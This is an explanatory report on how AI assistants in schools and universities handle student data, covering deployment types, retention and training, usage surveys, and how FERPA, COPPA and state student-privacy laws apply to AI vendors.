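# Security and Privacy Duties for AI Assistants in Schools and Universities

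## What does an AI assistant in a school or university see, and where does the data go?

An AI assistant is a tool that uses a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to answer questions, draft text or take actions for its user. Students ask assistants to explain concepts and check homework, and staff use them to plan lessons, write feedback and do office work. Much of this requires information about students, and institutions hold a great deal of it. The learning management system (LMS), such as Canvas or Blackboard, contains courses, submitted work, grades and messages. The student information system is the administrative database for enrolment and attendance. *Unmasking EdTech's Surveillance Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Nhando, 2026) reports that one such system, PowerSchool, held North American schoolchildren's names, addresses, birthdates, medical conditions, disability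 accommodations, disciplinary records and family income.

Conversations with an assistant add material that neither system was built to hold. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found in a December 2025 poll of UK undergraduates that 15% had used AI for friendship, company, advice or loneliness, and 8% for counselling or therapy provided only by AI. The transparency note for *AVA Playground*, a chatbot inside the Blackboard LMS, rules out discussion of a user's mental or physical problems, but students can still type about them.

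Several parties handle the data. The institution chooses the tool and sets the rules for it. The vendor supplies the tool and the model provider runs its language model, though one company may do both. Subprocessors, such as translation or hosting companies, handle data on the vendor's behalf. Students and staff type the questions and also appear in the records. Parents usually see none of this data, although US law gives them rights over younger students' records.

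### Four kinds of deployment

When a student or teacher uses a personal consumer account with ChatGPT, Gemini or a similar service, the AI company's consumer terms govern the conversation. The institution has no contract with the company, no logs and no way to delete anything. The assistant receives only what the user types or uploads, but that can be a lot, such as thirty students' essays that a teacher pastes in to speed up her marking.

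Under an education licence, the institution has a contract for the same sort of chatbot, with terms it can enforce. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 38% of students said their institution provided AI tools, up from 23% a year earlier and 9% in 2024. Advance HE, a UK higher education charity, reports that ChatGPT was by far the most common, followed by Microsoft Copilot. Some universities run their own platform. UMass Amherst, a public university in Massachusetts, uses one to offer models from several developers. With both licensed tools and university platforms, users still mostly supply the material by hand.

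An assistant built into the LMS or office suite can use the grades, files and messages already stored there, so nobody has to paste them in. Different people control these features. Western Washington University's *AI within Academic Tools* lists the AI functions in the university's software, the default setting for each and who can change it. In that list, several Canvas features are off until a teacher opts in for a particular course. In Blackboard, automatic replies to student messages stay off until an administrator and then an instructor enable them. The AI features a student encounters could therefore differ from course to course.

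An agent can also act in other systems. Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, sells one for teachers. It works through more than 500 Canvas APIs, the interfaces that let one program operate another, and instructors can preview its steps, according to Constellation Research's *Instructure launches IgniteAI Agent for Canvas, builds on Amazon Bedrock*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which hosts the agent, quotes an assurance that it "never acts on its own", but this is the suppliers' own account. Even with safeguards, an agent needs permission to change things as well as read them, so its mistakes can alter a course or a record, not just produce wrong text as a chatbot's do.

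### One question about a grade

Suppose a student asks the assistant inside her university's LMS why her history grade fell. The assistant looks up the gradebook, her last essay and a message from her teacher, sends them to a language model and returns an explanation. This example is a composite, but Blackboard sells a similar assistant, AVA, which can answer when a student writes to an instructor. Anthology tells students in its Blackboard help pages that AVA draws on "course information that's visible to you". Anthology also says students often ask about grades.

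The first data are the student's question, her identity, the course and the time. In Blackboard, she may not have intended to consult an AI. *How Blackboard’s AVA Supports Learning Without Replacing You*, a USC Upstate guide for teaching staff in South Carolina, explains that AVA appears after she clicks Send on a message to her instructor. Her question goes into the LMS. For the separate Playground chatbot, which does not connect to grades, Blackboard specifies that prompts, outputs and course names go into the institution's existing LMS database. Blackboard sets no retention period for them, so the institution's own rules for course records presumably apply.

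Next the software searches for relevant material. Many systems prepare for this by building an index before anyone asks a question. A model turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software later looks for passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. The index is another store of course data, and it has to last as long as the search feature does. According to Emory University's *Notes on Canvas & AI for Fall 2025*, Canvas keeps the index for its Smart Search in its own database, and the model that creates the index stores nothing. The search also has to respect the student's own permissions, so that it finds her grade but the assistant doesn't leak her classmate's.

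The software then combines the question, the grades, the essay and the teacher's message into one long text and sends it to the model provider. In the United States, FERPA, the federal law on education records, governs whether the institution may share the records this way. In the EU, the GDPR, the general data protection law, governs this, and the UK has its own version. The provider holds the whole text while it processes the request.

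It may not be obvious which company receives the data. OpenAI trained the models behind AVA's replies, but Microsoft runs them in its Azure cloud. UMass Amherst's *Security Architecture* cites published commitments from AWS and Microsoft not to share customer data with the companies that developed the models, and the university's contracts with both include those terms. Under such an arrangement, a label like "powered by Claude" does not mean that Anthropic, Claude's developer, has the student's essay.

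The chain of services can also be longer. NovoEd, which runs an online learning platform, first screens each question on its own servers for prompt injection, meaning text that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. If the question isn't in English, it then goes through Microsoft's translation service. A model from the company Cohere handles the search, and Claude drafts the answer. Both models run on AWS.

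Assistants also differ in where they process data. Blackboard runs the Playground for customers worldwide from a single AWS region in the eastern United States, except for customers on Amazon's US government cloud. A student in Leeds who used it would be sending her prompts across the Atlantic. AWS, by contrast, says the Canvas agent keeps student data in the customer's region. Blackboard says that automated checks at Amazon look for abuse and that no human reviews the inputs, and it refers institutions to Amazon's documentation for further details.

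The assistant's answer is also new data. "You lost marks because your analysis of sources was thin" is a judgement about the student, and it is stored in the LMS. USC Upstate tells instructors that the message thread keeps the complete record of the exchange for their review. AVA's opening message warns students that the instructor sees its suggestions.

Products differ in how long they keep chat data. UMass Amherst keeps chat histories on its platform until the user deletes them, and the university may in rare circumstances have to review data under its policies. It also offers a temporary chat, described as a "no-history, no-storage option", but it deletes those chats only after 30 days. Some assistants would also save a memory from the grade question, such as "has trouble analysing sources", which can last until someone removes it.

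### Answering, retention, memory, telemetry and training

People often confuse these five, which usually favours the vendor. Answering means the model processes the essay to produce one reply, and the model itself does not change. Retention means a copy of the prompt or reply stays on a disk afterwards, where it may sit unread for years.

Memory is a form of retention that can also affect the assistant's later answers. The software adds the saved note about analysing sources to the student's later conversations, perhaps in another course. Deleting the original chat may not delete the note.

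Telemetry is data about use rather than content, such as when a student opened the assistant, on what device, and how often she came back. Some of it is unavoidable. Blackboard, for example, limits each Playground user to a set number of messages in 24 hours, which it cannot enforce without counting each person's messages. A record of a student's visits at three in the morning may reveal something about her even if nobody kept her messages.

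Training uses data to change the model. It is the hardest of the five to undo because, as Nhando points out, a trained model retains patterns from its data even after someone deletes the original files. It is also the one vendors most readily rule out. AWS commits by contract that neither it nor the model developers will train on what passes through its service, and Blackboard says it has a similar commitment from Microsoft for its tool that helps instructors write feedback. These commitments offer real protection, but they do not settle how long anyone keeps the essay, who can read it or what else the company may do with it.

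An agreement between Microsoft and the American Federation of Teachers, a large US teachers' union, separates some of these uses. ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026) reports that Microsoft promised not to train AI on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for data that could help protect students. It also promised not to sell the data, advertise with it or use it for product development. The promise about product development adds protection because a company could study students' chats to redesign a feature without training any model on them.

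### Who uses these tools, and under whose rules

Such contracts cover only the tools that institutions have chosen, and much use happens elsewhere. Three of the better-documented surveys come from Stephenson and Armstrong, Common Sense Media (*Teens in the AI Era*, 2026) and EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff (*The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*). The research institute RAND published another, *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026), and the trade news site MeriTalk reports its figures.

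| Who answered | Sample and date | Use of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK full-time undergraduates | 1,054, December 2025 | 95% for any purpose, 94% for assessed work | Stephenson and Armstrong |
| US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 1,017, April 30 to May 14, 2026 | 70% for schoolwork | Common Sense Media |
| US middle school, high school and college students | 1,214, December 2025 | 62% for homework, up from 48% in May 2025 | Schwartz and Diliberti |
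| University staff and faculty | 1,960, September 29 to October 13, 2025 | 94% for work in the past six months | EDUCAUSE |

The British figure of 95% includes the use of translation tools and automatic captions; 56% had used AI to generate text. EDUCAUSE's respondents may also be keener on AI than their colleagues, since people who use AI are more likely to answer a survey about it.

Recent estimates of how many American schoolteachers use AI range from 59% to 85%, so the safest claim is that most do. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, found that 85% used it in the 2024–25 school year, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026). Education Week (2026) put the share at 61% in July 2025, up from 34% in December 2023. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports 59% of school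 educators for the past year. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that educators' use held steady over the past year, so growth seems to have stopped for now.

Much of this use bypasses the institution. Among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use tutoring tools. Of the same group, 44% had run into a block on a school network or device, and 59% of those, or about a quarter of the whole group, switched to a personal device. Among the adults in EDUCAUSE's survey, 56% had used AI tools that their institution did not provide for work, although only 10% said it provided none of the tools they wanted. In Britain, 95% of students use AI and 38% say their institution supplies it, so at least 57% use AI without knowing of a tool their university provides.

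School rules lag behind AI use. In a 2025 RAND survey, 45% of US principals said their school or district had a policy on AI (eSchool News, *AI use is on the rise, but is guidance keeping pace?*, 2026). Stanford University's AI Index similarly found that half of schools have no AI policy, and only 6% of teachers call their school's policy clear, according to *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (Constantin, 2026). *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman) reports that of 2,069 US public school teachers surveyed between February 9 and March 2, 2026, 18% had received formal guidance, 48% only informal guidance and 34% none.

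Students are no better informed. In the Common Sense Media survey, 35% did not know or did not understand their school's rules, while 33% said they could use AI and understood the rules. Far fewer of the RAND students said AI was allowed. Only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers said their school permits it for homework, K-12 Dive reports. The questions differ, but a gap this wide suggests that many students are guessing.

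University staff have the same problem. Only 54% of EDUCAUSE's respondents knew of any policy on using AI for work, and even among cybersecurity and privacy professionals, 30% knew of none. EDUCAUSE infers that many institutions have no policy, since these professionals would be expected to know of one. In autumn 2026, New York City halted student use of AI for a year in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles did so through high school. Both are using the halt to audit their AI tools and technology contracts.

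## When may a US school share student records with an AI vendor?

A US school or university can usually share student records with an AI vendor without asking students or parents. The vendor must do work that the institution would otherwise do itself, stay under the institution's direct control and use the records only for that work. These conditions come from the regulations under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA). The U.S. Department of Education's *FERPA* reproduces the regulations in full. Their last major revision was in 2011 and they do not mention AI, so schools and their lawyers have to work out how rules written for contractors and paper files apply to chatbots.

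FERPA covers any school or university that receives money from a Department of Education programme, including through students' federal grants and loans. If one department of a university receives such money, the law applies to the whole university. It does not cover a private school that receives none.

### What parents and students can demand

A schoolchild's parents hold the rights. Either parent can use them unless a court order, state law or binding legal document removes that parent's rights. The rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering college, whichever comes first, so a 16-year-old at university holds her own. Her university may still show her parents her records in some cases, for example if she is their dependant for tax purposes.

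The parent or student who holds the rights can inspect the student's education records, and the institution must comply within 45 days. It must also answer reasonable requests to explain the records, which could be difficult when a language model wrote them. If a record is inaccurate, misleading or an invasion of the student's privacy, the parent or student can ask the institution to amend it. If the institution refuses, it must offer a hearing. If it still disagrees after the hearing, the parent or student can add a statement, which the institution must keep with the record and disclose along with it. A student could use this procedure to challenge an assistant's saved note that she "has trouble analysing sources", provided the note is an education record.

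An institution needs written consent before it discloses identifiable information from student records, unless an exception applies. The consent must be signed and dated, and it must specify the records, the purpose of the disclosure and the recipients. An electronic signature is enough if it authenticates the signer, but ticking a box to accept a vendor's terms of service is unlikely to meet all these requirements. An institution also cannot make students waive their FERPA rights as a condition of using an educational service. *A Comprehensive Review of the U.S. Department of Education FERPA Guidance*, from AACRAO, the US association of college registrars, cites the case of Agora Cyber Charter School on this point.

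### The school official exception

Collecting a signature from every family for every tool would be impractical, so schools rely on an exception for "school officials". The rule in Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008) extended this term, which once suggested teachers and office staff, to contractors and other outside parties that take over an institution's work. Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2026), a legal report for Congress, counts online educational services among these parties, so an AI vendor can be a school official.

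To qualify, the vendor must perform a service for which the institution would otherwise use employees. Answering questions about a course, drafting feedback and translating notices for parents easily meet this requirement, since teachers and office staff do these jobs now.

The institution must also have direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records. The regulations do not define direct control. They require a written contract for research studies but not here, though a contract is the obvious way to obtain control. The control must exist in practice as well as on paper. A university that cannot find out where a vendor keeps its chat logs, or get the vendor to delete them, would struggle to show that it has control.

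The vendor must also have a legitimate educational interest in the records. The institution decides what counts as one and must publish its criteria in a yearly notice to families. It must use reasonable methods, either technical controls or an effective policy, to limit each school official to the records in which they have such an interest. For a tutoring bot in a history course, the relevant records would include history essays but probably not disciplinary files. A policy alone is hard to defend for an assistant that can search a whole LMS, because one badly worded question may bring up records that nobody meant to open.

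Finally, the vendor may use the records only for the purpose for which the institution disclosed them. It may not pass them on without consent unless it does so on the institution's behalf and the recipient meets FERPA's conditions. Many AI vendors depend on this exception to send prompts to a model provider or other subprocessors. Institutions do not have to log disclosures to school officials, so a parent who asks for the log of who has received her child's records may not find any of these companies in it.

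The table applies the four conditions to a teacher who pastes students' essays into a personal ChatGPT account, to a chatbot under an education licence, and to a company that trains its own general-purpose model on student records.

| Condition | Personal consumer account | Education licence | Training the company's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work the institution would give to employees | Marking qualifies, but the institution has not outsourced it to this company | Usually met | Not met, since schools do not employ people to improve a company's model |
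| Direct control | Not met, since the company's consumer terms govern the data | Met if the institution can control use, storage and deletion | Very hard to meet, since the institution cannot take back what the model has learned |
| Legitimate educational interest | The teacher has one, but the institution has not recognised the company as an official | Met if the tool reaches only the records it needs | Doubtful, since the interest is mainly the company's |
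| Limits on reuse and redisclosure | Not met unless the company has accepted them | Met if the contract imposes them and the vendor complies | Not met if the institution shared the records only to get answers or feedback |

A teacher who marks students' essays through a consumer AI account has probably made an unauthorised disclosure, even if she meant well. FERPA restricts what institutions disclose, so a student who pastes her own essay into ChatGPT does not violate it, but she has no FERPA protection there either. An education licence is much safer but guarantees little by itself, because a university could still connect the tool to far more records than it needs.

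Vendors have better arguments on training than the table suggests. They can claim that improving the product is part of the service and write "product improvement" into the contract as a purpose of the disclosure. That may satisfy the limit on reuse, but the vendor must still be doing a job that the institution would otherwise give to its own staff. The argument is stronger if the vendor trains a model for one district, say to mark essays by that district's criteria, because the district benefits and can keep control of the model. Courts seldom interpret FERPA, so they are unlikely to settle either argument soon.

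### Are prompts and chat logs education records?

All of these duties depend on whether the material is an education record. FERPA defines education records as records that are directly related to a student and maintained by the institution or a party acting for it. They can take any form, from handwriting to computer files.

When a student asks the assistant in her LMS why her history grade fell, the software retrieves existing records. The Department and a few lower courts treat grades in a gradebook as education records, and a grade presumably remains an education record when it is copied into a prompt. The student's question and the assistant's answer are harder to classify.

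Most of that conversation is directly related to her, since it discusses her work and is stored under her account. A general question about the French Revolution reveals less about her, and someone could argue that it relates to history rather than to her. That argument is weaker if a teacher can open a list of everything she asked and when.

Whether anyone "maintains" the conversation is a bigger problem. In the main authority, *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), the plaintiffs objected to pupils marking one another's papers and calling out the grades. The Supreme Court held that these grades were not education records, at least until the teacher entered them in the gradebook. The Court thought "maintain" suggested a "filing cabinet in a records room" or a "permanent secure database", according to Cole's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2021). Pupils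 who mark papers do not maintain records as a registrar does. The Court expressly declined to decide whether FERPA protects grades on individual assignments after students hand in the work.

On a narrow reading of *Owasso*, a chat log resembles the student's graded paper. Nobody at the school files it, software may delete it after 30 days, and the student wrote half of it. A federal court in California reasoned similarly in *S.A. v. Tulare County Office of Education* (2009), holding that the agency maintained only those emails about a student that it had printed and put in his file.

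The definition also supports a broader reading. A vendor's server that stores every conversation under a student's name looks a lot like a permanent secure database, and the definition expressly includes records maintained by a party acting for the institution. AACRAO advises institutions to err on the side of privacy.

The broad reading seems right for logs that a vendor keeps for the institution and that staff can retrieve. The case for it is weaker when the vendor deletes a prompt as soon as the model has answered. It does not cover a student's personal ChatGPT account, because OpenAI is not acting for the school there.

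FERPA's exclusion for personal notes covers records, such as a notebook in a teacher's desk, that stay in the maker's sole possession, serve only as a memory aid and are shared with nobody except a temporary substitute. A teacher's conversation with an AI assistant about a pupil's behaviour probably does not qualify, because the vendor stores it and administrators may be able to open it. Students cannot use the exclusion for their own chats, because the statute, which Cole quotes, limits it to records of instructional, supervisory and administrative staff.

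The definition of education records also excludes the treatment records of college students and adult pupils, but only if a doctor, psychologist or other recognised professional, or an assistant to one, makes or maintains them. Records of a student's counselling sessions with a chatbot would rarely meet that condition.

If a school's chatbot logs are education records, the mother of a 15-year-old can read what her son asked, including questions about his health or sexuality. The school cannot destroy the logs while a request from her to see them is outstanding. She may see only the information about her own son, so the school would have to remove what he wrote about his friends, which could take time. If the logs are not education records, FERPA neither gives her access nor stops the school from sharing them with others. Because the same definition governs access and confidentiality, neither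 reading protects a student's privacy from both his parents and outsiders. FERPA sets no minimum period for keeping records, so a school could reduce the problem by deleting logs quickly, if state law allows.

Federal agencies are now arguing the parents' side of this dispute in cases about gender identity. LeRoy Rooker, who oversaw FERPA at the Education Department for 21 years, counts school counselling records and written records about a student's gender identity as education records (Chalkbeat, *Schools must share child gender identity info with parents*, 2025). The Department argues that schools cannot avoid FERPA by keeping such records in a separate file (Gibbs, *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information*, 2026). If that is right, moving a sensitive chat to a vendor's server would not avoid FERPA either.

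On December 2, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that schools must give parents records of a child's gender identity on request. Lumpkin (2026) notes in *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* that the opinion is not binding. California's attorney general has argued in a lawsuit that FERPA requires schools to disclose only education records, and only when parents ask. Even on California's view, a parent who asks for a chat log could be entitled to it, so a school should not promise pupils that it will keep their chatbot conversations secret from their parents.

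### De-identified data, directory information and studies

FERPA's consent rule covers only information that identifies a student. An institution, or a vendor that has received its records, may release data without consent after removing all identifying information and reasonably determining that nobody could identify a student from what remains, even by combining several releases or using other available information. The standard is whether a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could identify the student with reasonable certainty. Vendors have an incentive to use this route because FERPA's limits on reuse don't apply to de-identified data, so a vendor could train a model on them.

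De-identification works better for tables of test scores than for essays and conversations. A student who writes about her father's deportation, or about being the only girl on the wrestling team, may be recognisable to many people at her school without her name. FERPA lists handwriting and voiceprints as biometric records, which count as identifiers, so removing the name from a photographed worksheet or a voice tutor's recording is not enough. The vendor can decide for itself that records are de-identified, and the regulations do not require anyone to check its work in advance. A teacher who deletes the names before pasting essays into ChatGPT also has to deal with identifying details in the text, and has less time and fewer tools for doing so.

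Directory information means student details that the regulations treat as generally harmless to disclose, such as name, email address, photograph, date of birth and grade level. A school may disclose these details without consent if it has announced which ones it includes and given families time to opt out. It could use this rule to send a vendor names and email addresses for setting up accounts. The rule does not cover grades, essays or messages, so a school cannot rely on it for most of what an assistant does.

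The directory information exception has drawbacks even for setting up accounts. FERPA's limits on redisclosure do not apply to directory information, so a vendor that received a student list under this exception could pass it on. The exception also relies on parents noticing the school's announcement and objecting in time. A school can reduce both risks by naming specific recipients and purposes in the announcement. The school official exception is still better because it limits what the vendor can do with the list.

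Vendors might also invoke an exception for studies that improve instruction. The study must be for the institution or on its behalf, under a written agreement that states its purpose, scope and duration. The organisation conducting the study must destroy identifiable data when they are no longer needed for it. A study of whether a tutoring bot raises a district's maths scores could qualify. Training a commercial model would fit the exception poorly, because the company would be working largely for itself and could not easily destroy what the model had learned.

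### Who enforces FERPA

Students and parents cannot sue an institution for violating FERPA. The Supreme Court settled this in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), after leaving the question open in *Owasso* earlier that year. As a result, many questions about the law remain unanswered. The Congressional Research Service points out that courts do not routinely interpret FERPA in suits against schools. They more often consider it in disputes over evidence, special education cases and occasional Justice Department lawsuits.

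A family can instead complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office within 180 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The office can also investigate without a complaint. If it finds a violation, it tells the institution what to change and allows a reasonable time to do so. The Department can withhold payments, seek a cease-and-desist order or end the institution's eligibility for federal funds only if the institution still does not comply. Losing federal student aid could close a college, so colleges have reason to take the threat seriously, but officials may hesitate to carry it out over a careless chatbot deployment.

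Vendors face a different penalty. If the office finds that a vendor improperly passed on student records, failed to give notice of certain court orders and subpoenas, or failed to destroy data from a study, the institution that supplied the records must deny it access to student records for at least five years. The ban binds only that institution, so a vendor that serves thousands of districts could keep its other customers. A vendor that secretly trained its own model on student essays without sharing them would violate the limit on reuse, but the text does not clearly impose the five-year ban for that.

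FERPA is also weak on security. Institutions must use reasonable methods to limit staff access and to verify the identity of anyone who receives records. The regulations do not require encryption or security testing. They also do not require an institution or vendor to tell families about a breach, so families may not know to complain. State laws fill part of this gap.

Federal enforcement has become more visible in 2026, but the prominent cases concern parents' rights rather than software. On August 26, the Education Department announced an agreement with Topeka Public Schools over claims that the district had withheld information from the parents of transgender students, according to EducationCounsel (2026). On September 1, the Justice Department (2026) filed what it called a "first-of-its-kind" lawsuit against the public schools of Kansas City, Kansas. The Education Department opened investigations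 of five more districts in November. If the Kansas case reaches a judgment, the court could issue a rare ruling on what counts as an education record.

### Guidance and rule changes in late 2026

The U.S. Department of Education has encouraged schools to use AI without explaining in much detail how FERPA applies to it. In July 2025, the Department told its grant recipients that they may spend the money on AI if they follow existing law. In a letter on classroom technology dated August 20, 2026, it asked for a clear educational purpose and evidence that tools work. The letter is not binding and leaves rulemaking to states and school districts, according to EdSurge's *Department of Education Issues Long-Awaited Edtech Guidance for States and Districts* (2026). In late November, the U.S. Department of Education's student privacy site (2026) featured the Department's August letters about FERPA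 but nothing on AI.

One of those August letters could still affect AI tools in schools, because it also covers the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment. That law requires parents' written consent before a pupil takes part in a required survey, analysis or evaluation on any of eight sensitive subjects, including mental health, sexual behaviour and religious beliefs. The Department now treats any such survey that a district employee gives to a pupil as required, because pupils may feel pressure to answer. It also counts mental health screening tools that ask about emotional wellbeing as such surveys. On that reading, a school might need parents' written consent before a teacher has pupils answer a chatbot's daily questions about their mood. The reading is new, and EducationCounsel expects the Kansas City lawsuit to test parts of it.

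The Department has also promised to revise the FERPA regulations but has repeatedly missed its deadlines. A proposal to clarify the definition of an education record was due in January 2026, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025). In its agenda of July 4, 2026, the Department moved the date to September and listed disclosures to outside vendors and enforcement among the subjects, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). No proposal appears to have come out by early December. The revision could settle whether chat logs are education records and change the conditions for sharing them with vendors. Nixon Peabody, a law firm, speculates that it might also let parents and students sue for court orders against institutions that violate FERPA, which would reverse the practical effect of *Gonzaga*. It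 is doubtful that a regulation could do that without an act of Congress, since the Court based its decision on the statute.

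## What do US children's privacy law and state laws add?

FERPA regulates schools and affects vendors mostly through schools. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) regulates companies directly, but only when they collect personal information from children under 13. Congress passed the law in 1998, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule that implements it. State laws fill some of the remaining gaps, and California has now banned companies from training AI on identifiable student data.

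### Which companies and data COPPA covers

COPPA applies to companies whose websites or online services are directed to children under 13. It also applies to general-audience companies that actually know they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The duties fall on the company that runs the tool, not on the school that chose it.

A maths tutor for eight-year-olds is plainly directed to children, but a general chatbot usually isn't, so the duties of the chatbot's developer depend on what the developer knows about its users. A company that sells a district accounts for its third grade could hardly deny knowing that children use them. The notice that last amended the rule, Federal Trade Commission (2025), also defines "mixed audience" services, which are directed to children but do not mainly target them. These services may ask visitors their age first and apply COPPA only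 to those who say they are under 13, as long as the question does not encourage children to lie.

COPPA covers only information that a company collects from the child. It protects what a fifth-grader types into a tutoring bot, but it probably doesn't apply to comments her teacher types about her into a marking tool, because those come from the teacher. For those comments, the school has to rely on FERPA. Most high school pupils and nearly all university students are too old for COPPA to protect them.

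### Consent from a parent or a school

With a few narrow exceptions, a company must notify a child's parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects, uses or discloses the child's information. It must use a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person consenting is the parent. For example, it can ask for a credit card or set questions that a 12-year-old in the household could not answer. It can also compare the parent's face with a government identity document, if trained staff confirm the match and the company promptly deletes the images. Parents can later review what the company has collected, have it deleted and stop further collection.

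A company needs no consent for a recording of a child's voice if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, deletes it immediately, and collects no other personal information with it. A voice tutor that knows which pupil is speaking probably would not meet the last condition.

The FTC's guidance lets a school consent on parents' behalf, because getting verified consent from 25 sets of parents for every classroom tool would be slow, and a few would never reply. The school can do this only if the technology is solely for its use and benefit, with no other commercial purpose, according to the newsletter of the Public Interest Privacy Center, a US nonprofit (PIPC, 2025). For example, a school could authorise the company behind a reading tutor to use pupils' answers to choose their next exercise, but not to build advertising profiles.

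In 2023 the FTC accused Edmodo, a classroom platform, of using children's data for advertising and of leaving schools to handle parental consent without properly explaining what that required. Edmodo agreed to a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because the company could not pay.

### What the amended rule requires

The FTC published its amendments to the COPPA rule in April 2025 and gave companies a year to comply with most of them. The amended rule has been in full effect since April 22, 2026 (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*).

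The most important change for AI is that a company now needs a parent's separate consent before it gives a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The company may not exclude the child if the parent refuses. A disclosure is integral if the company needs it to provide what the user asked for, so a tutoring company can presumably send a child's question to the model provider that answers it without that consent. The FTC says disclosures in exchange for payment, for advertising or "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

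A company may still share children's chats with an AI developer for training if the parents separately agree. It is unclear whether this separate-consent requirement applies to a company that trains its own model, since it may not be disclosing anything to a third party. That company must still tell parents how it will use the data and get their ordinary consent. If it relies on a school's consent instead, training a model that it also sells elsewhere looks very much like another commercial purpose. In classrooms, the old guidance on school consent may therefore restrict training more than the new rule does.

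Companies must also post a notice on their website naming the third parties that receive children's data. This could help parents, who may not find these third parties in a school's FERPA log. But under the rule, a company that only supports the service's internal operations is not a third party, so some subprocessors may not appear in the notice either.

The new retention limits let a company keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purposes it was collected for, and never indefinitely. The company must publish those purposes, its business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it. For an AI tutor, this would cover chat logs and saved memories. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected requests to allow indefinite storage for purposes such as security or preserving a child's game scores, but a company can keep data for a fixed period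 after the child last used the service. The company still chooses the purposes, and the FTC accepts improving the service as one of them.

The rule also requires more security from companies than FERPA requires from schools. A company must have a written security programme and at least one employee to coordinate it. It must assess risks, adopt safeguards, test them regularly and review the programme every year. How much it must do depends on its size and how sensitive the data are. The FTC declined to require every company to use encryption or undergo outside audits. Before passing children's data to another company, a company must obtain written assurances that the recipient will protect the data, but the recipient's standard terms can be enough. A small tutoring company could therefore meet this requirement without negotiating with its model provider.

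The FTC and state attorneys general enforce COPPA, and families cannot sue under it. Recent cases have mostly concerned entertainment. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million over data from children who watched its videos on YouTube. Apitor, a technology company, settled the same month over third-party code in its app that had collected children's data without parental consent. An AI vendor that puts such code in a classroom app could face a similar case.

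### Why school consent is still only guidance

In January 2024, the FTC proposed to write schools' power to consent into the rule and define the educational purposes it would cover. It dropped both provisions from the final version because the Education Department had said it would revise the FERPA regulations on sharing records with third parties, and the FTC did not want to adopt rules that might conflict with them. For now, the FTC is enforcing the existing guidance. It will decide whether to try again after seeing what the Department does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm.

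PIPC calls this reason "a flimsy excuse". It points out that the FTC, not the Education Department, regulates vendors, and that the proposal would have imposed strong contract requirements on them. Without those requirements, schools have no clear federal standard to hold vendors to. Some campaigners instead wanted the FTC to end school consent, so that parents would decide about each tool. The School Superintendents Association warned that this would burden schools and might lead teachers to give up on educational technology.

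The FTC's caution was reasonable in early 2025, because different definitions from two agencies could have confused schools more. It is harder to defend now that the Department has missed its own deadlines. Schools can still rely on the guidance, but the FTC could change it more easily than a regulation.

Congress could also settle the question. The House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee unanimously approved a different bill in August, and the two chambers still had to resolve their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

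### California, New York and Illinois

State laws also protect older pupils, and many deal with security breaches, which FERPA barely mentions. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA) of 2014 was an early model. More than twenty states followed it, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a California advocacy group. New York's Education Law 2-d and Illinois's Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) place duties on schools as well as companies.

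California updated its law, now called KOPIPA, in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026) reproduces the bill, which also adds a separate chapter for higher education. The table includes these changes. The changes for schools should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for non-urgent California laws, and the changes for universities on July 1, 2027.

| | California (SOPIPA, now KOPIPA) | New York (Education Law 2-d) | Illinois (SOPPA) |
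|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that design or market services for schools, and firms working for them | School districts, the state education department and their contractors | Companies that serve schools, school districts and the state board of education |
| Sale and advertising | No targeted advertising; no sale except in a few cases, such as a merger | No sale and no marketing or other commercial use | No targeted advertising; no sale or rental except in a merger or similar deal |
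| Security standard | Reasonable measures that suit the data | Encryption and the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the federal standards agency | Reasonable measures that meet or exceed industry standards |
| Breach deadline | None in the student law; 30 days under the state's general breach law | Contractor tells the school within 7 days; school tells families within 60 | Company tells the school within 30 days; school tells families within 30 more |
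| Remedy | Action by the state; from 2027, private suits as well | Fines and a ban on receiving student data for up to five years | Action by the attorney general under consumer fraud law |
| Universities | From July 1, 2027 | Not covered | Not covered |

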